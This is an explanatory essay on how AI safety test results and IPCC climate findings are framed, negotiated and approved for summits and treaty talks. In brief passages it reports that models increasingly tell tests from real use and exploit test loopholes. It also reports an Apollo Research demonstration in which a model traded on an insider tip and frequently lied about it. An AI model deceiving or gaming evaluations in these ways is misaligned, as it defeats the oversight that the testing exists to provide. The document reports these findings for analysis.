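# How technical AI safety findings are shaped for summits and negotiations

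## How technical findings reach summits and negotiations

Since 2023, governments have held a series of international summits on advanced artificial intelligence. For these meetings they have commissioned tests of particular AI models and expert reviews of what such models can do and what harm they might cause. Before this work reaches a summit, people decide what question it addresses, who writes it, when it is published and how it is worded. Some governments then endorse the result while others hold back. These decisions matter because few ministers or diplomats can check the technical work themselves. The same decisions have arisen in environmental diplomacy for about four decades, through the treaties on the ozone layer and the climate.

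### Tests, assessments and declarations

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. The UK's AI Safety Institute (2024) lists four techniques. Testers can ask a model a fixed set of questions and score the answers, which is quick but shallow. In red-teaming, experts spend time trying to draw out the model's dangerous abilities or break its safeguards. Human uplift studies measure how much more a person with bad intentions could do with the model than with existing tools such as web search. In agent evaluations, testers give the model a goal and some tools, such as a web browser, and record how far it gets on its own.

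An AI safety institute is a government body that runs such tests and studies the risks of advanced models. Britain launched the first in November 2023 to test models, conduct research, and pass information between governments, companies and academics. The institute called itself a "secondary check". It is not a regulator and does not certify any system as safe, and the developer still decides whether to release a model. Institutes get access to models through agreements with developers. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

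The British and American institutes, and the network that links the national institutes, have all dropped "safety" from their names. The British body is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. By July 2026, when UK AISI reported on the network's meeting in Seoul, it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

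An institute produces test results, which describe how particular models performed on particular tasks. For example, the UK institute put 101 microbiology questions to a set of language models from 2021 to 2023 and found that accuracy had risen from about 5% to 60%. Another team with the same questions and models could repeat the test and contradict the result.

A scientific assessment is an expert review of existing evidence, commissioned to inform decisions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and made no policy recommendations. It concluded from many studies, for example, that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. An assessment can go wrong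 even when every study in it is right, because its writers may overlook other studies or weigh the evidence badly.

Governments negotiate the text of a declaration among themselves. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, they affirmed that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI", meaning among the most capable general-purpose models. The countries in attendance had to consent to that sentence, which names no model and gives no margin of error.

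The summit at Bletchley Park started all of this in two days. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that countries agreed the declaration on 1 November. On the second day they backed an expert report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a smaller group of countries and the leading AI companies agreed that governments should test the next generation of models before release. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" that explains why governments wanted evidence so early. Governments that act before the evidence is in may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

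### The AI summits

| Summit | Date | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, United Kingdom (AI Safety Summit) | 1–2 November 2023 | Risks of the most capable models, and how governments and companies could test them |
| Seoul, South Korea (AI Seoul Summit) | May 2024 | Safety again, with an interim version of the expert report from Bletchley |
| Paris, France (AI Action Summit) | February 2025 | A turn from safety towards "action", with company leaders beside heads of state |
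| New Delhi, India (AI Impact Summit) | February 2026 | Spreading the use and benefits of AI, especially in developing countries |
| Geneva, Switzerland (Geneva AI Summit) | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust": prosperity from AI, and its responsible and safe use |

India had scheduled the New Delhi meeting for 16–20 February, according to Rediff's *Switzerland to Host 2027 Global AI Summit in Geneva* (2026). The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the dates and theme for Geneva, and Swissinfo (2026) names the United Arab Emirates as host for 2028. Each summit has had its own declaration or statement, and some governments have not signed all of them.

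The summits have changed in character as well as theme. About 150 representatives came to Bletchley Park, while India opened its summit to 300,000 people. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes the Indian event as closer to a trade show than a policy conference, though Bengio did present the second edition of the safety report there. A finding about dangerous capabilities fit the agenda directly in 2023, but in 2026 even a well-supported one had to compete with questions about access, languages and economic growth. Other forums have also emerged. In July 2026 the United Nations brought all 193 of its member states to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, informed by its own scientific panel.

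### Science diplomacy

The exchange between research and foreign policy is called science diplomacy. Its usual vocabulary comes from a joint project of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). The Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2010) distinguished three activities. Science in diplomacy means scientific advice that informs foreign policy, such as an institute's test result that reaches a negotiator. Diplomacy for science means diplomatic work that makes international research possible. The agreement at Bletchley to let governments test unreleased models is a fair example from AI. Science for diplomacy means scientific cooperation that countries pursue to improve their relations. The standard example is SESAME, a particle-accelerator laboratory in Jordan whose founding members include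 both Israel and Iran.

Fifteen years later the two organisations dropped the scheme. In the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), they conceded that people confused the similar phrases and that many activities fell under more than one. They replaced them with two broader headings. "Science impacting diplomacy" covers scientific advice and cooperation meant to improve relations. "Diplomacy impacting science" covers both support for research and the ways states obstruct it, such as sanctions and visa restrictions. In 2010 the Royal Society had described science as a "non-ideological environment" for exchange between peoples. By 2025 it treated science diplomacy as a tool that states, and increasingly technology companies, use to pursue their own interests, for good or ill. Robinson, Adamson and colleagues (2025), in *Can science diplomacy keep up with a world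 in crisis?*, still found that the new framework oversimplifies the realities of power, politics and expertise.

The older terms remain useful for AI testing because the revision merges two motives that can shape a finding differently. When two institutes test a model together, they may want to inform their governments or to show that the two countries can work together, and often they want both. An institute whose main aim is the partnership has a reason to leave out a result that would embarrass its partner. In the 2010 report, John Beddington, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, similarly warned of a danger for scientists in the "diplomatic game" if others ended up using their science for political ends.

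### Five choices

The first choice is who requests the assessment, because that determines what it can cover. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, describe the resulting dilemma. A report confined to the risks of advanced AI can frustrate governments that worry more about missing out on the technology, among which they count China and France. A broader report takes longer and gives delegates more to disagree about.

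Independent scientists can draft findings quickly and in technical depth. Governments are more likely to accept the result if their officials help draft it, but Pouget and colleagues warn that this slows the process and that political interests may dilute the findings, especially where the science is uncertain. Companies hold much of the newest data on their own models but have commercial reasons to share it selectively.

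Publication dates tend to follow the diplomatic calendar. The British government issued its discussion paper on the risks of frontier AI on 25 October 2023, a week before the Bletchley summit, which gave delegates something to read beforehand. With such a deadline, authors also have to stop work in time for the summit, whatever the state of the evidence.

Before the Bletchley summit, the UK institute and the security firm Trail of Bits examined whether language models make cyberattacks easier for novices. They concluded that "there may be a limited number of tasks" in which a model could help. They hedged because the scores rested on expert judgement and the study had no comparison group of people working without a model. A speechwriter who drops "may" and "limited" makes the finding sound stronger than it was.

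The last step is endorsement, in which a government publicly backs a report. A government can take part in a report without endorsing it. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues, but the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. A hurried reader could easily mistake the list of nominating countries for a list of endorsements.

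### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

Scholars who study environmental assessments judge them by three criteria that also apply to AI. Credibility is whether users believe that the evidence and reasoning are technically sound. Relevance, which the literature often calls "salience", is whether a finding answers decision-makers' questions in time for them to use it. Legitimacy is whether those affected regard the process as fair and open to their views. All three depend on the audience. For example, whether a delegation believes a test result may depend more on its trust in the tester than on the quality of the test.

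In an invented example, an institute finishes a study three weeks before a summit on AI and crime. It gave 60 volunteers with no security training one day to break into a practice computer network. Thirty had an AI model to help and thirty had only web search. Twelve (40%) succeeded with the model and six (20%) without it. The estimated gain is 20 percentage points, but because the groups are small, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true gains that fit the data) runs from about −3 to +43 points.

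The institute could repeat the trial with 120 people in each group. If the same rates held, the interval would narrow to about 9 to 31 points, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation. But recruiting 240 volunteers takes four months, and the more credible finding would be less relevant once the ministers had left. If the institute publishes immediately, the ministers can consider the result while they are still meeting, but any statistician in an unfriendly delegation can challenge it.

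Suppose instead that it invites reviewers from a dozen governments, including the developer's own. Those governments would have less reason to call the testing rigged. But the review would use up the three weeks, and the reviewers would want to see the tasks. Once the tasks circulate, a developer can train its next model on them, and later scores mean little. The real UK institute keeps the details of its methods confidential because it fears manipulation. This protects the tests, but outsiders have to trust that they are fair.

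Some improvements take almost no effort. The institute can print the uncertainty interval beside the headline figure, and it can agree on the protocol and reviewers before the trial starts, when there is no summit deadline to meet.

### When shaping distorts

Nobody can bring a full technical report into a negotiation, so somebody has to shorten it. The invented trial could reach ministers as any of these sentences:

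- In a small trial, 12 of 30 novices broke in with the model's help and 6 of 30 without it; the gap could be due to chance.
- AI doubles the success rate of novice hackers.
- Government tests find no significant evidence that AI helps novice hackers.

A workable standard for shaping that clarifies is that the reader comes away with about the same belief as the people who ran the trial, as a minister would from the opening sentence. The claim about doubling and the phrase "no significant evidence" are both technically correct, but they distort the finding in opposite directions by giving the reader a wrong idea of how large or how certain the effect is. Distortion is not always political, since an overworked press officer can distort a finding without any motive. Politicization is a change in a finding's content, emphasis, timing or reception that is explained by political interests rather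 than by the evidence.

An ordinary summit demonstration can inform its audience but mislead anyone who forgets its caveats. For one shown at Bletchley Park, the research group Apollo Research set up a language model as a stock trader in a simulated firm, put it under pressure and gave it an insider tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time and frequently lied about it afterwards. In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute wrote that the summit demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and were not robust evaluation research. It added that this one was a single example and did not indicate how likely such behaviour would be in real use. Without that caveat, the 70% figure could be mistaken for an estimate of that likelihood.

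An outsider needs records to tell afterwards whether changes to a finding clarified or distorted it. Successive drafts show which sentences changed, and reviewers' comments show whether anybody gave a technical reason. A protocol written before the results shows whether the testers reported what they had set out to measure. If a finding was ready for months and appeared just before a negotiation, the delay needs an explanation, unless the institute had fixed the publication date before it knew the result. An outsider can also compare how the same body words similar results about a rival's models and about those of its own country's companies.

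None of these signs is conclusive on its own. A late change that suits the host government may also be a correction, and checking it against the underlying data would show whether it is. In AI, that check is often impossible. The UK institute committed to publishing only a selection of its results, with restrictions on proprietary information and information sensitive for national security, so outsiders can examine the wording of a published finding but usually cannot tell which findings were not published.

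## The IPCC: governments approve the summary line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the organisation through which governments review climate science. Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, founded it in 1988, and it has 195 member countries. It does no research itself. In cycles of five to seven years, hundreds of scientists review the published literature and write three long reports: one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation, which means cutting emissions. A synthesis report then combines them. Each report has a short summary for policymakers, which most officials and journalists read instead of the full text. Governments approve every sentence of the summary by consensus, with the authors present.

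Defenders of line-by-line approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that all governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". By this reasoning, which De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval*, a government that has agreed to a sentence at the IPCC cannot question it later at the UN talks where countries negotiate climate treaties. Negotiators do seem to expect findings to go through the IPCC first. Lahn (2020) reports in *Changing climate change* that when scientists showed them new work on emission limits in 2009, the negotiators replied that policymakers could not really consider it until it had done so.

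### From the outline to the last draft

Governments first decide whether to commission a report and when they want it. Experts then meet to draft an outline of chapter titles and bullet points, which governments negotiate and approve. De Pryck, who observed IPCC sessions from 2014 to 2022, describes delegates at this stage considering how different audiences might read individual terms. Oil-producing countries, for instance, have opposed references to "fossil fuel".

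Governments also nominate authors. The bureau, a group of climate experts whom governments elect for each cycle, chooses among the nominees. Hughes (2024) found in *The Politics of Approval* that just 14 countries supplied 60% of the people who drafted the summaries for the fifth and sixth assessments. The United States, Germany and Britain alone supplied 34%.

Three rounds of review follow. Experts comment on the first draft, experts and governments on the second, and governments alone on the last, according to *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, whose reporters sit in on UN environmental meetings. Most government comments ask for clearer language or more evidence. Authors also learn from them which passages governments will dispute. Authors check that they can defend each statement from the literature and consider whether it crosses some government's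 red line, and De Pryck notes that this can lead them to censor themselves. A finding dropped at this point never reaches the approval session, so an observer there would not know that it had been removed for political reasons.

Many governments never take part in the review. In an IPCC survey that Hughes cites, 6 of the 19 developing and transition countries that replied had reviewed nothing from the third or fourth assessment, and she suspects the true share was higher. A delegation that has done no review at home can make general remarks in the approval session but will struggle to argue about a technical sentence. After the last comments, the authors have roughly two weeks to redraft.

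### Approval, adoption and acceptance

The IPCC uses three different words for the agreement of governments, depending on the document.

| Procedure | Document | What governments do |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Every summary for policymakers | Discuss and agree the text line by line, in consultation with the authors |
| Adoption | The longer synthesis report | Discuss and agree the text section by section, in consultation with the authors |
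| Acceptance | The full report behind a summary | Agree that the report gives a comprehensive, objective and balanced view, without going through its text |

Governments approve a report's summary at a meeting of the working group responsible for the report. The whole Panel then meets to accept the report. The Panel can record substantial disagreements, but it cannot reopen the summary, because every government had the chance to attend the earlier meeting.

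Two rules keep the summary and the full report consistent. During the session, the authors check each proposed change against the full report. Afterwards, they may edit the full report only to match its wording to the summary or to make small editorial corrections. A suspicious reader could see these later edits as scientists rewriting chapters to suit diplomats. The IPCC guards against that charge with a written list of the changes, which anyone can compare with the accepted text.

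### In the approval session

A session usually lasts about a week. Delegates sit in alphabetical order of country and face a podium, where the scientists who wrote the section under discussion sit beside the chair. A screen shows the draft with the current sentence highlighted. Delegates ask to speak, comment and propose wording, and the scientists respond. In 1990 lobbyists for the oil and coal industries and for environmental groups could also suggest text. In 1995, during the approval of the second assessment, a co-chair asked them to leave the discussion to governments.

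Every government has the same right to speak, but a few do most of the talking. Hughes found that the European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions in the three working-group sessions of the sixth assessment. Of the 177 countries that attended at least one approval session for a synthesis report, 104 typically sent a single delegate.

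Authors can refuse a change that the full report does not support. They also choose the labels, such as "high confidence", that show how sure they are of a finding. At the session in Interlaken, Switzerland, in March 2023, Ecuador questioned the label on a sentence about rapid recent warming, and India asked to delete the sentence. The chair reminded them that authors decide the labels, and the sentence stayed, with one phrase amended. When Iran asked for text on natural causes of warming, an author objected that these causes had contributed minimally.

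But authors have no formal way to keep a true sentence if governments agree to drop it. Their leverage is the threat of a scandal. In 2014 governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from a synthesis report. The philosopher John Broome, one of the report's authors, recalled that he and his colleagues threatened to resign, which "made the delegates suddenly more cooperative", and that the two sides had a deal by the next day.

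When the plenary cannot agree on a sentence, the chair sends the dispute to a smaller meeting. If only a few delegations object, they meet the authors in a huddle at the back of the hall or in a corridor. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group, a scheduled meeting in its own room. Two delegates run it, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and both must stay neutral. Delegates ask the authors what a term means and sometimes send a photograph of the proposed wording home for instructions. Authors may leave the room to redraft among themselves or consult colleagues. Any agreed text goes back to the plenary, where a delegation that missed the smaller meeting can reopen the argument.

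At Interlaken, the draft named carbon dioxide and methane, in brackets, as the main greenhouse gases behind the warming. India, China, Brazil, Iran and Saudi Arabia wanted the names out. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that one of the huddles deleted the bracketed text and put the exact contribution of each gas into a footnote. The footnote gives more detail than the draft did, but readers who skip it no longer learn which gases were mainly responsible.

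Small delegations struggle to cover the smaller meetings because several run at once. Overruns also reduce attendance. The Interlaken session ran two days over, and by Saturday night many delegates from developing countries had left because they could not change their flights. Consensus among those who remain gives the summary less legitimacy than the list of member countries suggests.

A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak. If a government still disagrees, it can have its view recorded in a footnote or in the minutes. Most prefer the minutes, because few governments want to be named in the summary as the holdout. The three disputes below show what the changes can be about, and the next section covers statistical studies of how much the process changes the text.

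### "Appreciable" or "discernible", 1995

In November 1995 governments met in Madrid to approve the physical-science summary of the second assessment. The draft referred to an "appreciable" human influence on the climate. Governments instead approved the statement that the balance of evidence suggests "a discernible human influence on global climate".

An "appreciable" influence is fairly large, while a "discernible" one can be any size, as long as scientists can tell it apart from natural variation. The studies of the time mostly addressed whether such an influence could be detected, so the approved word, "discernible", was weaker but arguably more exact.

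The Saudi delegation, led by Mohammad Al-Sabban, an adviser to the petroleum ministry, objected repeatedly during the session while exchanging notes with the industry lobbyist Don Pearlman. The Saudis stayed away from a small meeting where delegates and authors agreed on wording, then attacked the result in plenary. Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper and told Al-Sabban that a member of his delegation could have attended. Al-Sabban answered that an author's job was "to serve the governments of the world, not to have an independent opinion". Hughes recounts that Al-Sabban gave way when Saudi Arabia was about to become the only country named in a footnote.

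The footnote rule gives a lone objector a reason to settle. It is much less effective against a group of large countries, because none of them would stand out. Attempts to weaken the language have also failed for other reasons. In 2007, China and Saudi Arabia proposed either removing "very" from the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the observed warming or qualifying the phrase, but the published summary kept "very likely".

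### The carbon budget, 2013

Until 2007, the IPCC presented climate policy mainly as a matter of governments choosing a concentration at which to stabilise greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, and economists working out the cheapest way to reach it. A chapter of the fifth assessment then introduced the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit before warming passes a given limit.

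In climate models, each tonne of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, no matter when it enters the air, because two effects roughly cancel out. Each additional tonne traps slightly less heat than the one before, because the gas already in the air absorbs much of the radiation at the relevant wavelengths. But the oceans also absorb a smaller share of each new tonne as they warm and take in carbon, so more of it stays in the air. Because each new tonne adds warming, countries have to bring emissions close to zero to stop it.

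Governments could see that much of the world's coal, oil and gas would have to stay in the ground, because known reserves held several times more carbon than the budget for 2°C. They could also see that somebody would have to decide how to share out what was left of the budget. When governments met in September 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage on cumulative emissions. A figure showing that temperature rises in a nearly straight line with emissions was also criticized for focusing only on carbon dioxide. Whatever the motive, that was a fair technical point, since methane and other greenhouse gases also warm the planet.

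Lahn found that the authors had heard rumours of trouble and had backed each sentence of the chapter with many references. During the session they stayed in touch with colleagues elsewhere, who ran new numbers whenever a delegate asked. The argument lasted into the early hours of the final day, with a press conference already scheduled. The objectors then gave in, and the section passed with some additions.

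The published summary contains carbon budgets, which no earlier summary had. For a better than 66% chance of staying below 2°C, it gives a limit on total emissions of about 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon counting only the warming from carbon dioxide, or about 790 billion after allowing for the warming from other gases. The second figure addresses the complaint about the other gases and improves the finding. By 2011 humanity had already emitted about 515 billion tonnes.

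The following year government pressure worked the other way. The synthesis report was to include a table of carbon budgets, and some developing countries that wanted a stricter target than 2°C asked for figures for 1.5°C, which researchers had barely studied. The authors feared that these countries would otherwise oppose the whole table, so they produced the figures specially, using models designed for higher temperatures. This made the table more relevant to those governments but less credible as science, even though nobody had weakened its findings. The table also compared the budgets with the world's fossil fuel resources. Governments accepted the comparison without a fight, and some of the scientists wondered whether Saudi Arabia had noticed it.

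### Countries grouped by income, 2014

The mitigation summary of the same assessment went to governments in Berlin in April 2014. The draft had figures showing greenhouse gas emissions for countries grouped by income. A contact group discussed them over three days and failed to agree. Governments then deleted four figures and all the accompanying paragraphs, including the pointers to the same material in the full report. The published summary breaks emissions down by gas and by economic sector, but readers have to look in the full report for emissions by income group.

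The classification mattered because the existing treaties divided countries differently. The 1992 UN climate convention lists developed countries in Annex I, and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emission targets only for them. In 2014 governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and many developed countries wanted to replace the old division. Sorting countries by income would separate China, by then an upper-middle-income country, from the poorest countries, which were in the same category under the convention. Hughes notes that the larger emitters had already resisted any analysis of the categories years before Berlin, when governments approved the report's outline.

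Many of the authors believed that governments had suppressed evidence. Several published the deleted figures in *Science*, and some complained that the result was a summary *by* policymakers. The economist Robert Stavins, who lost most of a section on international cooperation at the same session, wrote that delegates in the closed contact groups "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances". The objectors' stated reason supports him, because it concerned how policymakers would use the summary in negotiations for a new agreement, not whether the figures were accurate.

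The governments that objected could reply that the figures also reflected a political judgement. Emissions data do not determine how to group countries, and different groupings suggest different answers to who should cut first. In written comments on the final draft, China complained that it stressed growth between 2000 and 2010, a period short enough for the choice of first and last year to affect the result, and left out accumulated emissions per person. Another commenter pointed out that emissions had grown rapidly in only some of the countries outside Annex I. These objections were reasonable, even if the commenters had an interest in the outcome.

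Developed countries also lobbied. One comment that Hughes attributes to their side disputed the draft's statement that developed countries bear much of the responsibility for climate change, on the grounds that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. Another was a request to give Asian coal more prominence. A third was a question about which countries belonged to which income group, which the draft did not make clear. Since most of the drafting authors came from richer countries, delegates from other countries had some reason to wonder whether the income groups reflected a rich-country perspective.

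Both accounts are partly right. The objectors had a good case against showing income groups alone, but that was a reason to add other groupings, and deletion left policymakers with none. By the standard in the first section, removing the figures to protect a negotiating position was politicization. Nine years later, at Interlaken, governments handled a similar dispute better, though no country's place in a new treaty depended on the wording. India and several other developing countries wanted the summary to include the share of historical carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 1989 (58%) as well as the share from 1990 to 2019 (42%), while New Zealand, the United States and Australia stressed the recent acceleration. The authors confirmed that both numbers were accurate, and governments included both.

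### The timetable of the seventh assessment

In the current cycle, governments have fought mainly over whether all three reports of the seventh assessment should be ready by the time the second global stocktake ends at COP33, the climate conference in late 2028. Under the Paris Agreement, countries review their collective progress in a stocktake every five years, which is meant to inform their next national targets.

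The dispute over the timetable for the IPCC's seventh assessment began in Istanbul in January 2024, when the panel considered an invitation from the climate convention to align its reports with the global stocktake. Many delegations made this a priority and others found it worrying, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 16–19 January 2024* (2024). Governments had agreed the timetables for the two previous assessments "with little difficulty", according to a later Bulletin account quoted in Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is unprecedented in IPCC history*. They failed to agree on this one at six meetings in a row.

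Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want the reports by 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted. *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* (Basu, 2026) summarises their argument that a longer schedule would protect scientific rigour, ease the burden of review and allow more countries to take part.

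The two sides also measure the schedule differently. Climate Analytics (2025), a climate research institute, calculated that approval sessions in May, June and August 2028 would give a cycle of about six and a half years, much like the last two. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, counts from August 2025, when the bureau selected the authors, and gets less than three years. Both figures are correct, but the second is more relevant to authors and reviewers. Bomzan, who writes for the Third World Network, presents the slower schedule as a way to avoid "politicising" climate science by tying it to the stocktake, but a date that ensures the science misses the stocktake also has political consequences.

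The argument about capacity is serious, because many countries send one delegate and review nothing beforehand. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported from Lima in October 2025 that both camps appeal to it. But the least developed countries and small islands, which have some of the smallest delegations, want the earlier date, so capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. An interest in slower climate action would fit Saudi Arabia and Russia, which export oil and gas, though it does not obviously fit Kenya.

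The sixth failure came in Addis Ababa in October 2026. A contact group reduced seven options to four before the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session. Under two of the four, governments would approve all three reports between April and October 2028. Under a third, the mitigation report would slip to February 2029, and under the fourth, both the impacts and the mitigation reports would appear between April and July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake, which is the experts' part of the review, ends in June 2028, and under all four options only the physical-science report would be ready by then. Under the two fastest options, the other reports could still reach ministers at COP33.

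Delegates in Addis Ababa also failed to agree a budget, which put the IPCC's work at risk from the end of the year. They resumed online in December, and early on 4 December they agreed a budget for 2027 but put off talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea found the tone of the talks encouraging. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical-science group, called the IPCC's press release "optimistic" and even "misleading", because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions".

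Skea said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Unless that deadline had some slack, the postponement has given the governments that wanted a later date what they wanted, even though no one agreed to it. This can happen because the consensus rule lets any country delay a decision by withholding its agreement.

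### Whether to "welcome" the 1.5°C report, 2018

Governments themselves requested the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming when they concluded the Paris Agreement in 2015. Most research until then had focused on 2°C. In October 2018, in Incheon, South Korea, governments approved a summary which found that limiting warming to 1.5°C was still possible but would require "unprecedented" changes in all aspects of society. The United States then had a statement put into the meeting's record that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". The IPCC describes approval as a level of endorsement, so the United States was explicitly rejecting the ownership argument.

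Two months later the report came before the climate conference in Katowice, Poland. Most countries wanted the conference to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would only agree to "note" it. These decisions also need consensus, so the four countries could block "welcome". Hughes wrote in a 2024 article on Aberystwyth University's website that they were concerned their approval of the report would be taken as official support for the 1.5°C goal. The conference eventually welcomed the "timely completion" of the report and invited countries to use it.

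So approving the summary bound these governments less than Pachauri had claimed. The fight in Katowice was about what the conference should do with the findings, and the four could get their way without changing a sentence of the summary. Line-by-line approval seems to make it awkward for a government to call a finding false, but to leave it free not to act on that finding. De Pryck observes that campaign groups now cite the approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate change, where it helps that governments agreed to every line.

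## What government review changes, and what happens when it fails

The sessions in Madrid, Berlin and Interlaken are poor evidence of what governments usually do to a summary, because observers wrote most about the sentences that delegates fought over. Two groups of researchers have measured the changes, one by comparing drafts with approved summaries and the other by following thousands of written comments from governments. Both found that authors do much of the rewriting before delegates meet, but the two groups disagree about whether review improves the text or politicizes it.

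### Longer summaries

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) covers the eight summaries of the fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014. It compares the draft of each summary that governments received for written review with the text they finally approved. Excluding figures and tables, all eight grew, by amounts ranging from 17% for the 2007 summary on impacts to 53% for the 2007 summary on mitigation. In the fifth assessment, the average summary grew from about 8,300 words to about 10,500.

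Several disputed passages grew much more than the average. The 2013 text on cumulative emissions, which China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil had opposed, grew from 145 words to 275. A passage on the apparent slowdown in surface warming, which the press had covered before the session, grew from 54 words to 128. After journalists reported on a leaked draft of the 2014 impacts summary, its findings on global economic damage more than doubled in length.

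Large cuts were rarer. Mach and colleagues divided the number of words deleted from each summary by the number added. In six of the eight summaries, the ratio was between 0.07 and 0.17, so at most 17 words were deleted for every 100 added. The ratio was higher for the 2007 impacts summary (0.47) and the 2014 mitigation summary (0.33). Governments removed the figures on countries grouped by income from the mitigation summary, and its section on international cooperation shrank from 677 words to 233.

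Both exceptions came out of unusually tense sessions. The tension may have caused the cuts, but Mach and colleagues point out that earlier rewriting could also have caused the tension. If the authors had already rewritten much of the draft, delegates would have arrived to find unfamiliar text.

Government reviews of the same subject can end differently. Drafts of two of the 2014 IPCC summaries had a box of findings relevant to Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which commits countries to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. In the impacts summary, the box grew by a third after long discussion. In the synthesis report, governments could not agree on a similar box, and it was dropped. Mach and colleagues attribute such outcomes partly to the scientists who chair the sessions.

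These counts show that governments do not mainly cut text. They are much weaker evidence that governments do not dilute it, because the easiest way to dilute a sentence is to add a qualification. In its comments on the 2022 mitigation summary, for example, India asked the authors to add, after a mention of technologies, that deployment costs were "correspondingly higher". The authors declined the change, which would have made the summary longer and its message about those technologies less favourable. Additions can also make a summary more informative, as when governments at Interlaken included both periods of historical emissions.

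### Reasons for the revisions

Mach and colleagues therefore classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 summary on impacts by purpose. The summary's authors made 598 of them before the approval session, mostly in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during the session. Mach and colleagues assigned each revision up to two purposes from a list of eleven. The table shows eight of these purposes as shares of all those assigned at each stage, leaving out typographical adjustments, background context and changes that the approval rules required.

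| Purpose of the revision | Before the session | During the session |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 20% | 13% |
| Scientific rigour | 18% | 10% |
| Explanation | 12% | 14% |
| Emphasis | 9% | 12% |
| More complete examples and concepts | 8% | 15% |
| Relevance to policy | 6% | 15% |
| Degree of qualification | 5% | 6% |
| Balance | 3% | 5% |

The changes in the session were fewer but longer, making up a third of the revisions but almost half of the growth in length. Many added examples that delegates wanted. Delegates approved three long tables of examples fairly quickly because the authors could add to them without reopening an argument. Mach and colleagues conclude that face-to-face discussion makes authors respond more fully to what governments need, and that approval usually adds value, except in sessions where consensus fails and large deletions may distort or politicize a summary.

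However, the four researchers were judging their own work. One of them, Christopher Field, had co-chaired the group that produced the 2014 impacts summary. In Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*, he called the approval process "a little jewel". All four worked at the same institution, and they relied on their familiarity with the text and the reasons behind each change. Insiders know things about a revision that outsiders would have to guess, but it is awkward for them to report that governments distorted a summary they helped to write.

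The list of purposes also has no entry for protecting a national interest. A coder would have to file a change made for that reason under emphasis, balance, degree of qualification or even relevance to policy. The first three together account for 23% of the purposes during the session and 17% before it. Many of those changes were surely sensible, and some may have strengthened the findings, but the classification does not distinguish them from political ones.

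De Pryck argues that the practices meant to give governments ownership of IPCC reports can make the reports irrelevant to policy. The emissions figures that governments deleted in 2014 are one example.

The results were mixed on the critics' other complaint, that approval makes the summaries harder to read. Flesch scores, which are higher for text with short words and sentences, rose in four of the eight summaries. These scores are a crude guide here because abbreviations such as "ppm" count as short words. On several other measures, the summaries were about as readable as professionally edited ones from the World Bank and the US National Climate Assessment, though most had more abstract, technical wording. Most also became more explicit during review about how their ideas were linked.

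### The fate of 3,646 comments

Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, are more suspicious of government review. They collected all 4,954 comments that governments submitted on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. They excluded comments that covered several passages, made several points or only corrected the language. They also excluded comments from the European Union because it is not a single country, which left 3,646.

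Two research assistants compared the draft with the authors' revised version and recorded, for each comment, whether the authors had changed the text to address it and whether they had deleted anything. The assistants agreed with each other on 86% of comments for the first question and 94% for the second. The authors incorporated 31% of the comments, and 8% led to a deletion. The rule for incorporation was generous, since it counted any change that met the comment "in language or in spirit", whether the change altered one word or a whole finding.

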